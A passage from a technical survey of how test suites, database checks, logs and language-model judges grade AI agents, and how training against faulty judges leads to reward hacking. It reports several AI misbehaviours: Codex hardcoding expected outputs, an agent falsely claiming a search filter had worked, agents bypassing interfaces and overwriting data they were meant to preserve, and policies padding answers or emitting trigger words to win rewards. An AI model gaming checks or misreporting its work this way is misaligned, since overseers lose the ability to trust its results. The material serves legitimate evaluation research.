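These figures are better evidence of what the suites can accept than of how often agents exploit them. A patch can differ from the reference and still be correct, so the last column of the table is the safer measure. Rajan also showed the models the key tests and the beginning of the reference patch, and asked them to cheat. Agents that cannot see the tests have more difficulty exploiting their weaknesses. The tasks also came from only two projects. But the difference between the two models does show that a suite's error rate depends on the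 model being tested. Tests that reject one model's wrong patches may accept those of a more capable model.

Rajan's figures for ordinary work are lower. He examined 873 patches that had passed their tests, from a collection used to train a coding model. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on a case described in the issue, and an AI reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. No person checked the reviewer's labels, and two further AI reviews gave a range of 6.4% to 10.5%.

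### Tests that reject correct programs

Hidden tests can also be too strict. Rajan reports that OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and found that at least 59.4% of 138 difficult tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), experienced engineers reviewed each task at least six times, and OpenAI had chosen the tasks because models performed inconsistently on them. The 59.4% therefore doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the faulty tasks, about 82 in all, make up at least 16% of its 500 tasks.

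In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, were broken, partly because of incomplete or misleading instructions. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the corrected release, reports that its team repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). Rajan found that 23 of 100 sampled tasks still accepted a wrong patch after these repairs.

Hidden tests often check for a requirement that the instructions leave out. For example, the instructions may ask for a function that loads a settings file, while the hidden tests require a function called `load_settings`, so a correct function with another name fails. This kind of hidden information does not help the judge, because no agent could have worked out the name.

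Other faults come from the reference solution. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a task whose expected outputs came from a faulty reference solution, so 48 of its 102 additional tests required wrong answers. For the input "Aaa", the expected output was 0, but the correct output was 1.

Faulty tests may also encourage cheating. Nine EvilGenie problems had tests that rejected valid outputs or broke the problem's own rules, and Codex hardcoded the expected answers on four of them. It did so on only one of the other 145 problems. For some of the nine, there was hardly any other way to pass the visible tests.

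Stricter tests can catch more incorrect patches, but they can also reject correct ones. The SWE-ABS team wrote additional tests for SWE-bench Verified and found that, for 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests depended on particular details of the reference patch. After the team revised or removed these, the new tests rejected about a fifth of the patches that had previously passed. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

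It is hard to say which kind of error is more common, because auditors tend to find the kind they look for. Rajan tried to get wrong patches accepted, while OpenAI studied tasks on which models struggled. *Veritas* (2026) looked for both kinds of error in the checking programs for 82 tasks from another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam. Of its 158 findings, 91 involved checks that were too lenient and 29 involved checks that were too strict.

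### What better tests change

HardTests, a dataset by He and colleagues covering 26,600 contest problems, shows how much a test suite can improve when its designers look for likely mistakes. GPT-4o wrote some inputs directly and wrote programs to generate larger ones. For some of these programs, it first described plausible but flawed solutions, then designed inputs that would make them fail or run out of time. The team used up to eight human-written solutions per problem to produce the expected outputs and kept only tests on which solutions agreed.

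The table compares HardTests with two older suites on the hardest problems. Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct programs that the tests accept.

| Tests | Precision, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Recall, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Precision, GPT-4o | Recall, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 10.8% | 100% | 57.7% | 91.6% |
| TACO | 17.8% | 90.0% | 63.3% | 74.8% |
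| HardTests, directly written inputs only | 8.0% | 95.0% | 47.3% | 99.8% |
| HardTests, all inputs | 55.9% | 95.0% | 82.4% | 96.4% |

The directly written inputs were mostly small, so they rarely exposed slow programs. Adding the generated inputs raised precision considerably and reduced recall little or not at all. The comparison treated the official contest verdicts as correct, although the AtCoder audit shows that they can be wrong.

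Every test suite had lower precision on programs written by Qwen, the weaker model. One reason is that a weak policy submits more wrong programs for each correct one. If tests accept every correct program and 5% of wrong ones, and the policy is right 5% of the time, about half of the accepted programs are wrong. If the policy is right 80% of the time, only about 1% are. Lenient tests are therefore most harmful when the policy rarely succeeds, unlike errors in an answer key, which matter most when the policy is nearly always right.

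The HardTests paper, by He and colleagues, also compared its tests with TACO's as a training reward for Qwen3-4B, a small 2025 model, on about 5,000 problems. Before training, the model solved 38.5% of a separate set of 105 problems on a single attempt. That figure fell to 37.0% after training with TACO's tests and rose to 39.4% with HardTests. The share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 56.2% to 57.1% with TACO and to 64.8% with HardTests. With only 105 problems, the single-attempt difference is weak evidence that the quality of the tests affected what the model learned. The difference over ten attempts, equivalent to eight more problems solved, is better evidence.

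## What do environment state and execution logs tell a judge that the agent's report does not?

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on one order, and the agent replies, "I've refunded your order." The agent may have made the refund once, not at all, or twice. Or it may have made the refund once and also changed the customer's delivery address without being asked. Its report is the same in each case. The table gives the verdicts of four judges, assuming each reads its evidence without error and the order's status is "refunded" whether the agent made one refund or two.

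| What happened | Judge reads the report | Judge reads the log | Judge looks up the order's status | Judge compares the whole database with the expected one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One refund | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| No refund | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Two refunds | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Refund and address change | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

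Only the first outcome is right. If all four are equally likely, a judge needs 0.81 bits of information to reach the verdict. The report supplies none, the status lookup supplies 0.12 bits, and the log and the full comparison each supply all 0.81. A true observation of the environment can therefore be of little use to a judge if it covers too little of the environment.

The log and the final state can also each miss something that the other shows. If the payment provider accepts the refund request and declines it an hour later, the log shows a successful call but the customer hasn't received the refund. If the agent deletes the customer's account and then restores it, the final database looks normal, and only the log shows the deletion.

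### Comparing the final state with a target state

*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, grades by comparing databases. A language model plays the customer, and the agent can read or change the shop's database only by calling functions. Grading takes three steps:

1. The benchmark's designers write down in advance the database changes that a correct agent would make.
2. When the conversation ends, the grader makes those changes to a fresh copy of the database.
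3. The agent passes if its own database matches this copy and its messages contain any figures the customer needed.

In one task, the only correct change is to return one item from one order and refund it to a particular credit card, and the agent's messages must include "54.04" and "41.64". The agent can look up anything else and word its messages as it likes. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) calls this final-state evaluation. It adds that τ-bench can also check the agent's actions and messages, but that most tasks leave those checks out of the main reward.

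This method combines both kinds of privileged information. The database contents are observational, and the target state is derivable because somebody worked it out from the customer's request and the shop's rules. The target state is in effect a reference answer in the form of a database, and like any reference it can be wrong or too narrow. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), the designers tried to avoid targets that were too narrow by writing each request so that the rules allow only one correct outcome.

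Later benchmarks have extended the method. τ²-bench includes technical support tasks in which both the customer and the agent can change the state. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) has 1,000 tasks in ten domains. In each task, the agent first builds a form for the user to fill in, and the final database must exactly match the expected one.

### Full and partial completion

An exact-match check gives little detail about how an agent performed on a long task. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 desktop tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one of them, the agent has to match receipts with bank charges, find employee details in an old report and react to an email that arrives while it works.

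The grader checks the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, which the agent can meet in any order. The partial score gives credit for the checkpoints the agent met, and the binary score counts only tasks where it met every checkpoint. The table shows each model's best result in June 2026.

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
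| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% |

A few missed checkpoints can cause a gap of this kind. An agent that met each of 27 checkpoints with 95% probability, independently, would complete only a quarter of its tasks. The choice of score can also change a ranking, since GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.7 on partial score but 5 points behind on full completion. As a training reward, the partial score would distinguish between failed attempts, but it could also reward an agent that finds the right order and never refunds it.

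Checkpoints can allow reward hacking. If the task is to find the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the waypoints, an agent can pass with a driving route. The team looked for such loopholes with adversarial tests, human reviewers and trial runs by strong agents.

A language model judges whatever a program can't check, such as whether an email suits its context, and these judgments make up 11.5% of the total score. In *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a later test on the same tasks, one model, Qwen3.7-Plus, served as the agent, the simulated user and this judge. Programs still determined most of the score, so it mattered less that the judge was no more capable than the agent.

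### Errors in state checks

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed one agent's full records on 112 τ²-bench tasks. The grader's verdict was wrong on 11 of them, with 8 false negatives and 3 false positives.

In one false positive, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred them to a human without making either return. The target state also contained no returns, so the agent passed. In one false negative, a customer who was cancelling two flight reservations asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the grader required "1628", which included flights the customer was cancelling. The database matched the target state in both cases, and the errors came from what the designers expected the agent to do.

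*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks and found that 23 (15.3%) were not the agent's fault. In 16 cases the agent had done the task, and in 7 the task was impossible. On the original OSWorld, 10 of 57 failures were wrongly recorded. One task there asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. On WorkArena, whose grader checks specific fields in business records, none of the 24 failures was wrongly recorded, although a sample this small is compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%. The review covered only recorded failures, so it can't show how often these graders accept bad work.

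Sometimes the grader doesn't run. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined τ-bench airline results on HAL, a public leaderboard. HAL's general-purpose agent often ended conversations in a way that didn't trigger grading. The grader scored only 51% of the agent's conversations, and HAL stored the rest as failures. When Liu graded the unscored conversations, the agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, which closed a 13-point gap with an agent built for the benchmark.

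Most of that gain came from tasks where a correct agent only looks things up. An agent that doesn't change the database passes these tasks whether or not it helped the customer, so a state check is much weaker evidence of success here than on tasks that require a change. On tasks that required a change, accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%.

### Judges that read what the agent did

In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could judge web agents from a record of their work. Experts labelled 1,302 attempts by four agents on five benchmarks. The team then compared these labels with the verdicts of 12 model judges and of the benchmarks' own rules. The models are now old, but the comparison shows how much a verdict depends on what the judge sees.

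| Judge | What it used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' rules | Checks written for each task | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o | The agent's reasoning and actions, and a text outline of the final page | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | The agent's reasoning and actions, and a screenshot of the final page | 68.1% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | A model-written summary of how the pages changed | 52.5% | 82.4% |

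The rules rejected many good attempts, but when they accepted an attempt, they were right more often than any model. Many of the false negatives came from matching text. For example, a rule with the expected answer "Acadia National Park" rejected a full sentence containing that name.

Seeing the final page helped less than the refund example would suggest. A GPT-4o mini judge had a precision of 60.7% when it saw only the agent's reasoning and actions. Adding a screenshot raised this to 64.5%, a text outline to 61.5%, and both together to 62.1%. The judge had to find the relevant part of a whole page, whereas the rules check details their designers chose for each task. A small judge may extract little of the information on a page.

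The agent's own reasoning also misled judges. One agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge believed it. In another case, the judge overlooked the absence of a purchase from the record. The user had asked the agent to buy a box of cereal, and the agent put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge described the purchase as complete.

Vaghasiya and colleagues also found more errors where a language model did the judging. On LiveMCPBench, where a model reads the agent's actions and final response, 29 of 95 verdicts were wrong, compared with 11 of 112 on τ²-bench. The agents and tasks differed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the grading method. By default, the LiveMCPBench judge writes new criteria for each task every time it runs. Over 23 complete runs with the same settings, scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, although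 some of that variation came from the agent.

### Showing the judge the expected action

Besides a log of what the agent did, a judge can receive the "gold" call, which is the function call an expert expected the agent to make. In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the same outputs with and without the gold call. The outputs were responses to spoken requests from Confetti, a collection of conversations that require function calls. The table gives the average share of outputs the two judges accepted.

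| Model being judged | With the gold call | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 80.4% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 77.4% | 83.6% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 69.6% | 76.6% |

Judges were more lenient without the gold call, as they usually are without a reference answer. For GPT-Realtime-1.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, the difference was statistically significant with both judges. But some of the extra acceptances were reasonable. When a user asked about the capital of Jamaica, the model correctly described Kingston. The gold call was a search for "capital of Jamaica". Both judges rejected the answer when they saw that call and accepted it when they didn't.

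Laskar and colleagues had no human labels to show which setting gave more accurate verdicts overall, but the gold call brought the judges closer together on one model. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 8 percentage points more of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live's outputs than GPT-5 did without the gold call, and the difference was 3 points with it. The gold call may therefore have limited a judge's preference for a related model, while also making both judges reject good alternatives.

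For a refund, the gold call would help a judge recognise the right function and order number, but the judge would still need the log or the database to know whether the agent called that function and whether the call worked.

### Who writes the log, and who can read it?

If a judge checks the agent's report against a log that the agent can't write to, the agent can hide only what the log leaves out, as Mahran's theory of independent channels implies. The records that Lù and colleagues' judges read were partly written by the agent, because they mixed its actions with its own commentary. An agent with full access to the machine that stores its log could also edit the entries.

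A log can be wrong about what the agent did even if the agent never altered it. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records on HAL. The grader had made the correct changes in the agent's software environment, which added them to the list of the agent's actions. In 58 records, the agent had called no functions, but the list contained the complete correct sequence. In the refund example, a judge reading such a record would see a refund that the agent never made.

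Liu tested the effect by replaying the recorded actions. For tasks with at least two expected actions, the replay reproduced the recorded reward in 70% of the records, and in 92% after Liu removed the grader's entries. HAL's maintainers confirmed the problem and posted a warning in October 2026, but left the archived records unchanged. Liu recommends labelling every recorded action with its source.

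Logs can also be too long for a small judge, which could easily miss the call that matters. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task when it made one call at a time. A program can shorten the log first. For the refund, it could list every call that changed the database, including the second refund and the address change. As with the source documents in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a small part of the log may be enough, but only if the program keeps the part the judge needs.

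### Side effects and goals outside the record

Comparing the whole database catches an unrequested address change, but not harm outside the database. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent uploaded a software project as instructed and exposed a secret key in one of the project's files. A check that looked only for the uploaded project would pass the agent. Another agent noticed that the disk had 398 MB left and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, which filled the disk. OSWorld 2.0 has separate checks for side effects on some tasks, but these detect only the side effects that the designers anticipated.

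A judge reading the log could in principle notice harm that nobody had foreseen, but Lù and colleagues' GPT-4o mini judges were poor at this. Experts had marked only about 7% of the side effects the judges reported, so a developer using judges like these would have to review about 14 warnings to find one real side effect. The judges found 32% of the real side effects when given a screenshot and 76% when given no view of the page. Stronger judges may do better.

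Environment state can't show whether an agent met some goals. The database shows whether a refund went through, but not whether the agent explained it clearly. A log shows whether the customer agreed to the refund first, but somebody still has to decide whether the explanation was good enough. In Tool-Veritas, Vaghasiya and colleagues' own benchmark, programs check the facts, and a language model judges qualities such as communication only if the factual checks pass. The benchmark's verdicts matched the experts' in 401 of 420 cases, and all 19 errors were rejections of good work. The team designed both the tasks and the grader, so other benchmarks may be harder to grade this way.

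### Does the information keep its value as agents improve?

In theory, environment state should stay useful as agents improve. Lù and colleagues applied the same judge and rules to four agents of different ability, which allows a rough test. The table shows success rates on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of common websites.

| Agent | According to experts | According to the GPT-4o judge | According to the rules |
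|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The rules underestimated the two best agents most, by 24 and 17 points, compared with about 4 points for the other two. Better agents have more successes to miss, but the shortfall was also larger as a share of their successes (44% and 39%, compared with 11% and 18%). The two best agents may have found more solutions that the designers hadn't foreseen, or just worded their answers differently. Four agents on one benchmark are weak evidence of a trend, and many of these rules compare text instead of checking a database.

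The weak point is probably the target state rather than the observation of the actual state. A stronger agent's report can't replace looking up the refund any better than a weaker agent's can. But a mistake in the target, like an error in an answer key, matters more when the agent is usually right.

Stronger agents may also be harder to keep away from the records a judge relies on, because they can work through code and files instead of the visible interface. In *OSWorld 2.0*'s analysis of 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agents extracted hidden application data in about 14% and bypassed the visible interface in about 33%. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces. In one task, it edited a spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a row it was supposed to preserve.

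## What happens to the advantage when a model is trained against the judge?

If a judge grades a fixed policy, its accuracy can be measured once and relied on afterwards. In training, the policy changes in response to the verdicts, so a judge that is accurate at the start may not stay accurate. Even if the policy receives only rewards and never sees the privileged information, the judge's advantage can shrink, either because the verdicts gradually reveal the information or because the policy learns to produce work that the judge wrongly accepts.

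### How much a verdict reveals

A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, and less when one result is much likelier than the other. If the policy passes 2% of the time, the average verdict carries only about 0.14 bits, because most verdicts are expected failures. A score such as the number of tests passed out of 100 can carry up to 6.7 bits, because it has 101 possible values.

A policy that learns about a secret only through verdicts cannot gain more information about it than the verdicts carried, by the data-processing inequality. For example, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on 32,000 arithmetic problems, with four attempts at each. The verdicts could reveal at most four bits about any one answer, too few to specify a three-digit number, which takes about ten.

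That protection weakens if training returns to the same problems many times. Eventually an attempt passes, and the policy can memorise it. If the judge has a complete answer key, the memorised answer is right, but the policy may not have learned to solve other problems. If the judge has hidden tests, the policy can learn which cases they cover and neglect the rest. The policy learns much less of lasting use from verdicts if the secret changes each time. Learning that one order went through does not help an agent guess the database record for the next one, and a judge that uses Freivalds' check draws a new random vector for every product.

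### Reusing the same hidden tests

Statisticians studied this problem before developers trained language models on verdicts. Suppose researchers score k models on a test set of n hidden items. If they choose all the models in advance, the largest error in the scores is of order √(log k / n). If they choose each model after seeing the earlier scores, the error can grow to order √(k / n). With 10,000 items and 100 models, and ignoring constants, the error is about 2 percentage points in the first case and can reach about 10 in the second.

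Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The Reusable Holdout*, showed that a test set stays reliable for far longer if the system limits what it reports and adds a little noise. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, applied a similar idea to competition leaderboards by reporting a new score only when a submission clearly beats the best one so far. With k submissions and n test items, the error in the best score is then at most of order (log(kn) / n)^(1/3). For 10,000 items, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises this bound only from about 11 points to 12, whereas √(k / n) rises from 10 points to 100. These formulas omit constant factors, so the individual values are unreliable, but the difference in growth still holds.

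*Controlling Bias in Adaptive Data Analysis Using Information Theory* (Russo and Zou, 2016) shows that if the judge's answers reveal I nats about a test set of n items, the chosen model's score exceeds its true performance by at most √(I / 2n) on average. A hundred pass/fail answers about whole models reveal at most 69 nats, which limits the average excess to 5.9 points on 10,000 items. If only 2% of the answers are passes, the limit is 2.2 points.

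These are worst cases, and older evidence suggests that ordinary reuse did much less harm. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) examined more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. It compared scores on test data that competitors had queried repeatedly with scores on data used only once, and found little sign of substantial overfitting. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced a new test set for ImageNet, an image collection that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models that did best on the old images also did best on the new ones, which suggests that the drop came more from harder images than from overfitting.

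The Kaggle evidence may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Competitors submitted a limited number of entries and decided for themselves what to try next. By contrast, each of Egashira and colleagues' training runs used 128,000 verdicts, and an algorithm adjusted the policy directly to raise the reward.

### Random errors and repeated errors

Any leak of privileged information through verdicts builds up gradually, but a judge's errors affect training from the first step. How much harm those errors do depends largely on whether the policy can cause them.

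Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a collection of simple Python problems, and deliberately corrupted the test results. In their main experiment, they decided at random each time whether to reverse the results for a whole group of answers to the same problem. At reversal rates up to 20%, the model's score stayed within 0.01 of the 0.890 it reached with clean results. At 30% it fell by 0.02, and from 40% it fell substantially. The intervals are wide, and at 20% the data are compatible with a loss of 0.029.

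The arithmetic of group comparisons explains why training can survive so much noise. GRPO adjusts the policy according to each answer's advantage A, which measures how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Reversing every verdict in the group turns A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

At p = 0.2, the average signal is 60% as strong as without noise and still points in the right direction.

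A policy can't exploit errors like these, because nothing it writes makes them more likely. But most errors that real judges make recur whenever an answer has a certain property. Egashira and colleagues built such errors into a judge for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With an error-free judge, training raised the accuracy of their models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, from about 20% to about 90%.

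| The judge's error | Effect on the policy's true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reverses some verdicts at random | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Rejects every answer written in English | Much slower progress |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
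| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to almost zero |

When the judge wrongly rejected good work, it mostly just slowed training, because the policy could learn to avoid whatever triggered the rejection. When the judge rejected answers in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

Wrongly accepting bad work was more harmful. The judge that accepted close answers had the exact answer to every sum, and its only fault was the margin it allowed. After about 50 steps, nearly every wrong answer fell within that margin. All the answers in most groups then received the same reward, so the policy had little to learn from.

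The two trigger words had different effects because the model behaved differently when it used them. It earned the reward for "Certainly" by opening with that word and then doing mostly correct arithmetic. It earned the reward for "python" by writing Python-like code and making up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, under an error-free judge, of the answers that contain the trigger. In tests with many three-token phrases, common phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause a collapse, while those with a positive one tended to stop progress early. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage usually disappeared during training without doing harm.

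A judge's error rate before training is a poor predictor of how well training will go. In one test, Egashira and colleagues had the judge accept close answers only if they fell on one side of the right answer, which halved the accepted range. This judge made fewer errors at the start, but training went worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

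When the models had stopped improving too early, using an exact judge on one step in ten mostly restored progress. Preventing a collapse required an exact judge on every second step, and even then the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

### Training with weak tests

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports a preregistered experiment from July 2026 on the errors of an existing test suite, whereas Egashira and colleagues designed their judges' errors. The suite, MBPP, has about 3 tests per task, and an extended version, MBPP+, has about 105. The experiment used three small models from different families (Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B). In each pair of runs, one copy of a model was trained with the original tests as its judge and another with only the extra tests. The tasks, computing budget and other settings were the same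 for both. Each model had five pairs of runs, and each run had 400 steps on 250 tasks.

In the main Qwen runs, the weak tests gave 8.4 points more reward during training than the stronger tests. But on held-out tasks scored with the stronger tests, the copy trained with the weak tests was only 0.2 points behind the copy trained with the stronger tests. The one-sided 95% upper limit on this difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point margin set in advance. The upper limit was also below that margin in the other two model families.

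False positives also did not become a larger share of the accepted programs. In the Qwen runs, they made up 14.5% of accepted programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that could be due to chance. The share was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for deepseek. Further 800-step runs with Llama and deepseek showed no growth, although a rise of about four percentage points could easily have gone undetected in the Llama runs.

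The false positives were concentrated in tasks that a quick check had flagged before training. The check sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. In the flagged tasks, 45.9% of the accepted programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% in the others. The untrained models already produced most of the characteristic wrong outputs. On the task pattern with the most persistent errors, the 55 programs confirmed as wrong were all different, so the policy had not settled on one faulty program.

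A simple model shows how training can reward false positives without making them a larger share of what the judge accepts. Suppose that, on some task, 40% of a policy's programs are right, 10% are wrong but pass, and the rest fail. Right and wrong programs that pass earn the same reward, so suppose that training makes both more common by the same factor. If the policy eventually passes every time, 80% of its programs are right and 20% are wrong. The judge now overstates the policy's accuracy by 20 points instead of 10, but that accuracy has doubled, and false positives are still a fifth of what passes. Training has selected among the kinds of programs the policy already wrote, without teaching it to seek out errors in the judge.

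This mechanism can still be harmful. In 12% to 14% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so the whole positive signal went to programs that the stronger tests rejected. Some of these programs were correct and were rejected only because the stronger tests were faulty. A review of all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs confirmed 47.6% as wrong (interval 36% to 61%).

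The small held-out difference is only weak reassurance, because training improved the models by just 2 to 3 points on held-out MBPP tasks. Bad rewards had little improvement to spoil, and a loss of 0.75 points would be a considerable part of it. On harder contest problems, He and colleagues' better tests produced a clearer benefit over ten attempts. The held-out result therefore applies to small models trained for a few hundred steps on short, easy tasks.

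### Training with an overoptimistic judge

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can compute the right score for every answer, so that it can measure precisely what a policy learns from a faulty judge. The task is to explain why a set of access rules allows or blocks a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool it uses and the user's authorisation level, and there are 124,416 possible requests. A program can try every combination and list the smallest sets of features that settle each decision.

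The exact judge gives an explanation a high score if it cites the features that matter (recall) and leaves out those that don't (precision). An explanation loses points if it is too long or states the wrong decision. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model against this judge for 150 steps, then repeated the training with seven kinds of degraded judge. In the repeat runs, the model received only the degraded judge's reward, but the exact judge still scored every answer.

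Before training, the team measured each judge's selection error, the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. A judge that can't tell better explanations from worse ones has a selection error of 0.5. Where a table cell has two scores, they come from separate runs. The model started with a true score of 0.731.

| Judge | Selection error | True score after training |
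|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only: checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency: checks that the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only: ignores unnecessary features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Noisy: misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Noisy: misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
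| Noisy: misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Coarse: confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated: lacks one of the access rules | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model: reads which features the explanation cites | 0.090 | 0.865 |

In the first run with the sufficiency judge, the judge's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations. In one case late in training, it cited eight features when only three determined the decision. Those eight were enough to settle the decision, so the judge gave full credit. The recall-only judge also encouraged padding.

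The outcome-only judge failed differently. The policy almost always stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps every explanation earned full reward, which left no training signal. With so little signal, the policy drifted without improving.

The sufficiency judge had the complete and correct access rules, while the outdated judge lacked one. Yet the outdated judge did no measurable harm, because it still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones, even where its scores were wrong. The ranking matters more than the scores when training by group comparison. Correct information protects a judge only if its scoring rule uses that information to penalise the faults a policy can learn.

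The noisy judges' results look inconsistent with those of Plesner and colleagues because the two sets of noise rates measure different things. A judge that misreads each of ten features with a probability of 15% gives a corrupted verdict on about 80% of explanations.

Arunkumar and colleagues summarised the damage, meaning the true score lost compared with training on the exact judge, as roughly

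damage ≈ β × s × u,

where s is the selection error and u is the share of steps that provide a training signal. The constant β was 1.81 for judges that overrated explanations on average and 0.77 for judges that underrated them. An underrating judge wastes some of the training signal, whereas an overrating judge can reward a fault that the policy then learns. The team fitted these constants after the original runs, so the formula needed an independent test.

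That test supported the pattern but not the numbers. The team repeated the experiment with different software and further settings, including a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency judge did damage in all 10 new runs, by more than two standard errors in 7, but the damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. Adapter size, numerical precision and further training did not explain the difference. The fitted constants fell to 0.565 and 0.175, and their ratio was again above 1, although its interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5.

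The policy trained with the sufficiency judge also padded its citations on real access rules. It had the highest combined score for precision and recall of any version tested, because citing nearly everything happened to raise the score on those rules. The padding was not apparent from the combined score, but the separate figures suggested it. Recall was 0.965, while precision was 0.702, tied for the lowest of any version.

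### Why one policy exploited the judge and the other did not

Training length doesn't explain the different results, since padding appeared within 150 steps and the weak tests did little harm over 400 or even 800. The policy that learned to pad was larger (4 billion parameters, compared with 1 to 1.5 billion), but the tasks also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

A more likely explanation is that padding works on every request, whereas a wrong program in MBPP was specific to its task and no help on the next. A policy that learns to cite one more feature can do so everywhere, without knowing which features matter. The reward also distinguished padding from honest but incomplete explanations, but in MBPP a wrong program that passed earned no more than a right one.

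The policy also has to be able to discover the behaviour. In the replication, padding did almost no damage (0.017) to a weakly prepared Phi model, but the damage rose to 0.087 after longer initial preparation raised the model's starting score from 0.672 to 0.764. Egashira and colleagues likewise found that a trigger's initial frequency affected whether the model learned it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment for studying this directly, in which known biases are added to a judge and each is analysed for how easily it can be discovered and exploited.

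Results from small models are a poor guide to what stronger policies will do with the same tests, because a stronger policy might find a shortcut that works on many tasks, and its false positives may be harder to notice. In an exploratory test for *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro read programs without running them and tried to tell false positives from correct programs. Its AUC was 0.89 on the small models' programs but only 0.62 on its own, where 0.5 is chance. The difference need not come from judging its own work, since the two sets contained different programs and a second judge did about as badly on DeepSeek's.

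### Weak judges with good information

A judge with a rubric that lists the necessary facts still has to decide whether an answer contains them, and a policy can learn which incomplete or inexact answers the judge accepts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Both judges used the same rubrics, which the policy did not see in training.

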